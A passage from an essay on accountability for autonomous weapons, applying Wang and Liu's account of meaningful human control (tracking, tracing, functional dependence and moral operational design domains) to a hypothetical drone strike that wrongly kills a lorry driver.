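| The pilot saw a clear picture of the lorry for 30 seconds and did nothing | The pilot | Yes |
| The aircraft gave three seconds' warning while the pilot was evading a missile | The designers of the warning, and whoever assigned the pilot four aircraft | No |
| Jamming cut the link after the pilot gave the order | Whoever decided what the aircraft may do without a link | Only if the pilot had good reason to expect the jamming and could have held back |
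| An update let the software fire with less confidence, and nobody told the pilot | The people who approved and issued the update | No |

The pilot has the same formal authority in all four cases, so a rule that assigns responsibility by authority alone would not distinguish between them. The argument by PLA writers that only a commander can bear responsibility has the same weakness.

Wang and Liu cite a principle from Frank Flemisch and colleagues that would avoid this: a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. In the earlier illustration, jamming cut the pilot's chance of stopping an error from about a half to 19%. Under this principle, the pilot's responsibility for catching errors should shrink too, and whoever sent the aircraft into heavy jamming should take on more.

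### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control. *Tracking* requires that the system's behaviour respond to the relevant moral reasons of people in the situation. *Tracing* requires that its behaviour and effects be traceable to at least one person, such as a designer or user, who has an adequate technical and moral understanding of the system. Wang and Liu emphasise that neither condition requires anyone to operate the machine in real time.

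We can apply tracking to the wrong strike by asking what the aircraft would have done if the facts had been different. The pilot wanted to destroy the launchers, but also had a strong reason not to kill civilians. An aircraft that stops and requests new orders once the column has scattered responds to both reasons, even if nobody is watching it. An aircraft that attacks any large vehicle left on the road doesn't, although an alert pilot with a working link might compensate by calling off the attack. Engineers could test for tracking by repeating a simulated attack with an ambulance in place of a launcher and checking whether the aircraft holds its fire. The lorry driver's death alone doesn't prove that tracking failed, because a system that responds to the right reasons can still misread a blurred picture, as a person can.

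Tracing might fail if the necessary understanding is split between several people and no one has all of it. The pilot understands what it means to kill a civilian, but may not know that last month's update made the software worse at recognising lorries. An engineer may know this without knowing that anyone would send the aircraft to a road with civilian traffic. The air force could fix this by telling pilots about such weaknesses, or by having someone who knows both the software and the mission approve the attack.

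Tracing should not be used only after an accident to find a culprit. If nobody had the required understanding before the flight, the aircraft wasn't under meaningful human control, and the people who allowed the flight are accountable for that. Otherwise a defence ministry could satisfy the condition on paper by naming a junior officer as responsible, which would create another moral crumple zone.

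Good records make it easier to trace responsibility for a machine's errors. Wang and Liu recommend recording the choices that designers make, such as which data to use and how confident the software must be before it acts. They also want logs of the software version, its operating state and the circumstances of each use. These should be enough to establish what happened and who made the important decisions, even if they don't explain everything that happens inside a learned model. The target-selection records in the Senate bill would serve this purpose. In war, however, an enemy that shoots down an aircraft may destroy its log, jamming can stop the aircraft from sending a copy, and the armed forces may classify whatever survives.

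### Whether control makes trust legitimate

Wang and Liu use tracking and tracing to answer whether people can trust machines. Like Baier, they think trust requires good will, which a machine doesn't have. They therefore describe what people call trust in AI as "functional dependence", which rests on how people expect the machine to perform. This dependence can give people a false sense of security, because they can't see how the system works and may respond emotionally to a humanlike manner. It can also lead to a responsibility gap. Tracking would correct the false sense of security and tracing would close the gap, making the dependence a legitimate form of trust.

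The proposal for tracking is useful in practice. Makers of automated cars define an "operational design domain", the conditions in which a car can drive itself. Wang and Liu endorse adding a moral version that states where a system should and shouldn't operate. It might bar the aircraft from identifying vehicles without human help on roads with civilian traffic. A pilot who knew this would know better when to distrust the aircraft's labels.

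Tracing is less relevant to whether the pilot should trust the aircraft's identifications. An aircraft with excellent records and a well-informed officer in charge may still misidentify 30% of vehicles, while one with poor records may misidentify only 1%. Knowing who will answer for a mistake doesn't make it less likely. A pilot who knows that an aircraft is officially under human control might even be less careful, much as the presence of a crew made Patriot's automatic mode seem safer than it was.

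Wang and Liu could reply that accuracy is a matter of functional dependence and that legitimate trust also needs control. That is reasonable, but it makes control a condition for asking pilots to depend on a machine, not evidence that the machine is reliable. It also suggests that the pilot's trust, in Baier's sense, is in the people responsible for the aircraft.

Their view that control makes trust legitimate seems to be the opposite of Taddeo's view that supervision excludes full trust, but control in their sense doesn't require supervision. If the aircraft responds to the right reasons and a well-informed person is responsible for its use, the pilot can leave it unwatched without giving up meaningful human control.

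This is harder to achieve in war than in driving or medicine, the fields from which Wang and Liu take their examples. The maker of an automated car can say that it shouldn't drive itself in heavy snow, and nobody is trying to hide the snow from the car. An enemy will try to draw an aircraft outside the conditions its designers approved without the aircraft detecting the change. If the aircraft might not detect it, either someone has to watch the aircraft or its permission to fire has to expire before the conditions are likely to change.
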